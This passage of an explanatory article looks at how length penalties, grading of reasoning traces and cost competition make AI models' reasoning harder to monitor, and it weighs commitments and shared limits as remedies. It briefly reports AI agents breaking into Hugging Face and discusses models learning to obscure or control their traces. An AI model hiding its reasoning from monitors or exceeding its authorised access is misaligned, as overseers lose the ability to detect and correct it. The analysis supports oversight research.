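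Developers could also test each training problem with reasoning turned off and apply the length penalty only to those the model fails, where the accuracy reward protects at least some of the written steps. Arora and Zanette's formula pushes only for brevity on problems that the model always solves, which are likely to include many that it could solve without a trace. Under the change, the model would keep its longer traces on easy problems, so training would save fewer tokens. The extra text might also be an explanation written after the model had reached its answer, so developers would still have to test whether it helped a monitor.

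Another possibility is to read the activations themselves. Pachocki proposes training monitors with direct access to the network's internals and combining them with trace monitoring. He also hopes to improve traces by learning how different training objectives and uses of computation interact. OpenAI is looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without teaching them to obscure their reasoning, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's admission that these efforts may not be enough. According to Understanding AI, interpretability, the study of how models compute internally, has so far produced few practical ways to supervise them.

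### What developers disclose and promise

OpenAI's main commitment concerns the content of traces. Pachocki writes that the company has tried not to supervise the reasoning process, and that it hid the traces of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users largely to avoid pressure to make the traces look good. Leaving reasoning unsupervised is becoming harder because models now mix it with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions.

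Developers can also break the rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic said that it did not train on traces for Claude Opus 4.5. *Astra is hard to monitor* mentions accidental training on traces at Anthropic as a possible reason why earlier Claude models controlled their traces better than OpenAI's models did.

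A developer that promises not to grade the content of reasoning traces can still reward short ones. Mistral has been more specific and published the size of its length penalty for Magistral. Other developers could report whether length affected the reward, how strong the penalty was and how much the traces shrank. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model writes less because it compresses its reasoning or because it needs less text.

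Several Google DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg and Anca Dragan, co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, as did researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their support for its call to measure monitorability and take it into account doesn't commit their employers to do so.

OpenAI has acted on the measurement part, reporting controllability in its system cards since GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from the company's test suite and code for the score. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but it released Astra after measuring a substantial decline. A commitment would constrain such decisions more if it set a minimum score and specified what the developer would do when a model fell below it.

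### Why one developer pays and others need not

A developer that keeps longer traces pays for every extra token, and its users wait longer. Suppose two developers offer equally accurate answers, and each can spend 4 cents per request on a hard-to-monitor model or 6 cents on one with fuller traces. If both choose fuller traces, either one can switch and undercut the other by up to 2 cents. Each developer saves money by choosing the cheaper model whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that all developers could monitor their systems.

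Users notice price and speed, but they may not reward the developer that pays more, especially if they see only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. On an internal test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra with 22% fewer tokens. OpenAI also cut the price of output tokens by 20%, from $50 to $40 per million. Together, the two changes would reduce the output bill for those tasks by about 38%. Output tokens include answers as well as traces, so the figures don't show how much of the reduction came from shorter reasoning, but any competitor that wanted longer traces would have to compete with them.

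Mint's *Caution*, an opinion piece, argues that Astra has started a race in which companies gain an advantage by making their models' reasoning less visible. Still, a developer benefits from being able to read its own models' traces. Much of what is known about the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, comes from the agents' traces. But the developer bears the whole cost of fuller traces, while some of the benefit goes to outsiders whom a misbehaving model might harm.

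A shared rule could remove the advantage of switching first. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to trace monitoring, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects new capabilities to emerge at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.7. Publishing perplexity also has a competitive drawback, which OpenAI acknowledges, because it shows rivals where the company stands.

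draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to the length of the tasks its models can do without a trace. That would help outsiders judge where to set a limit. But a limit on perplexity alone would not cover compression, because a developer could stay below it and still use a length penalty to remove most of a model's written reasoning. The rule would also need a test of the finished model's traces, run by someone with access to the originals.
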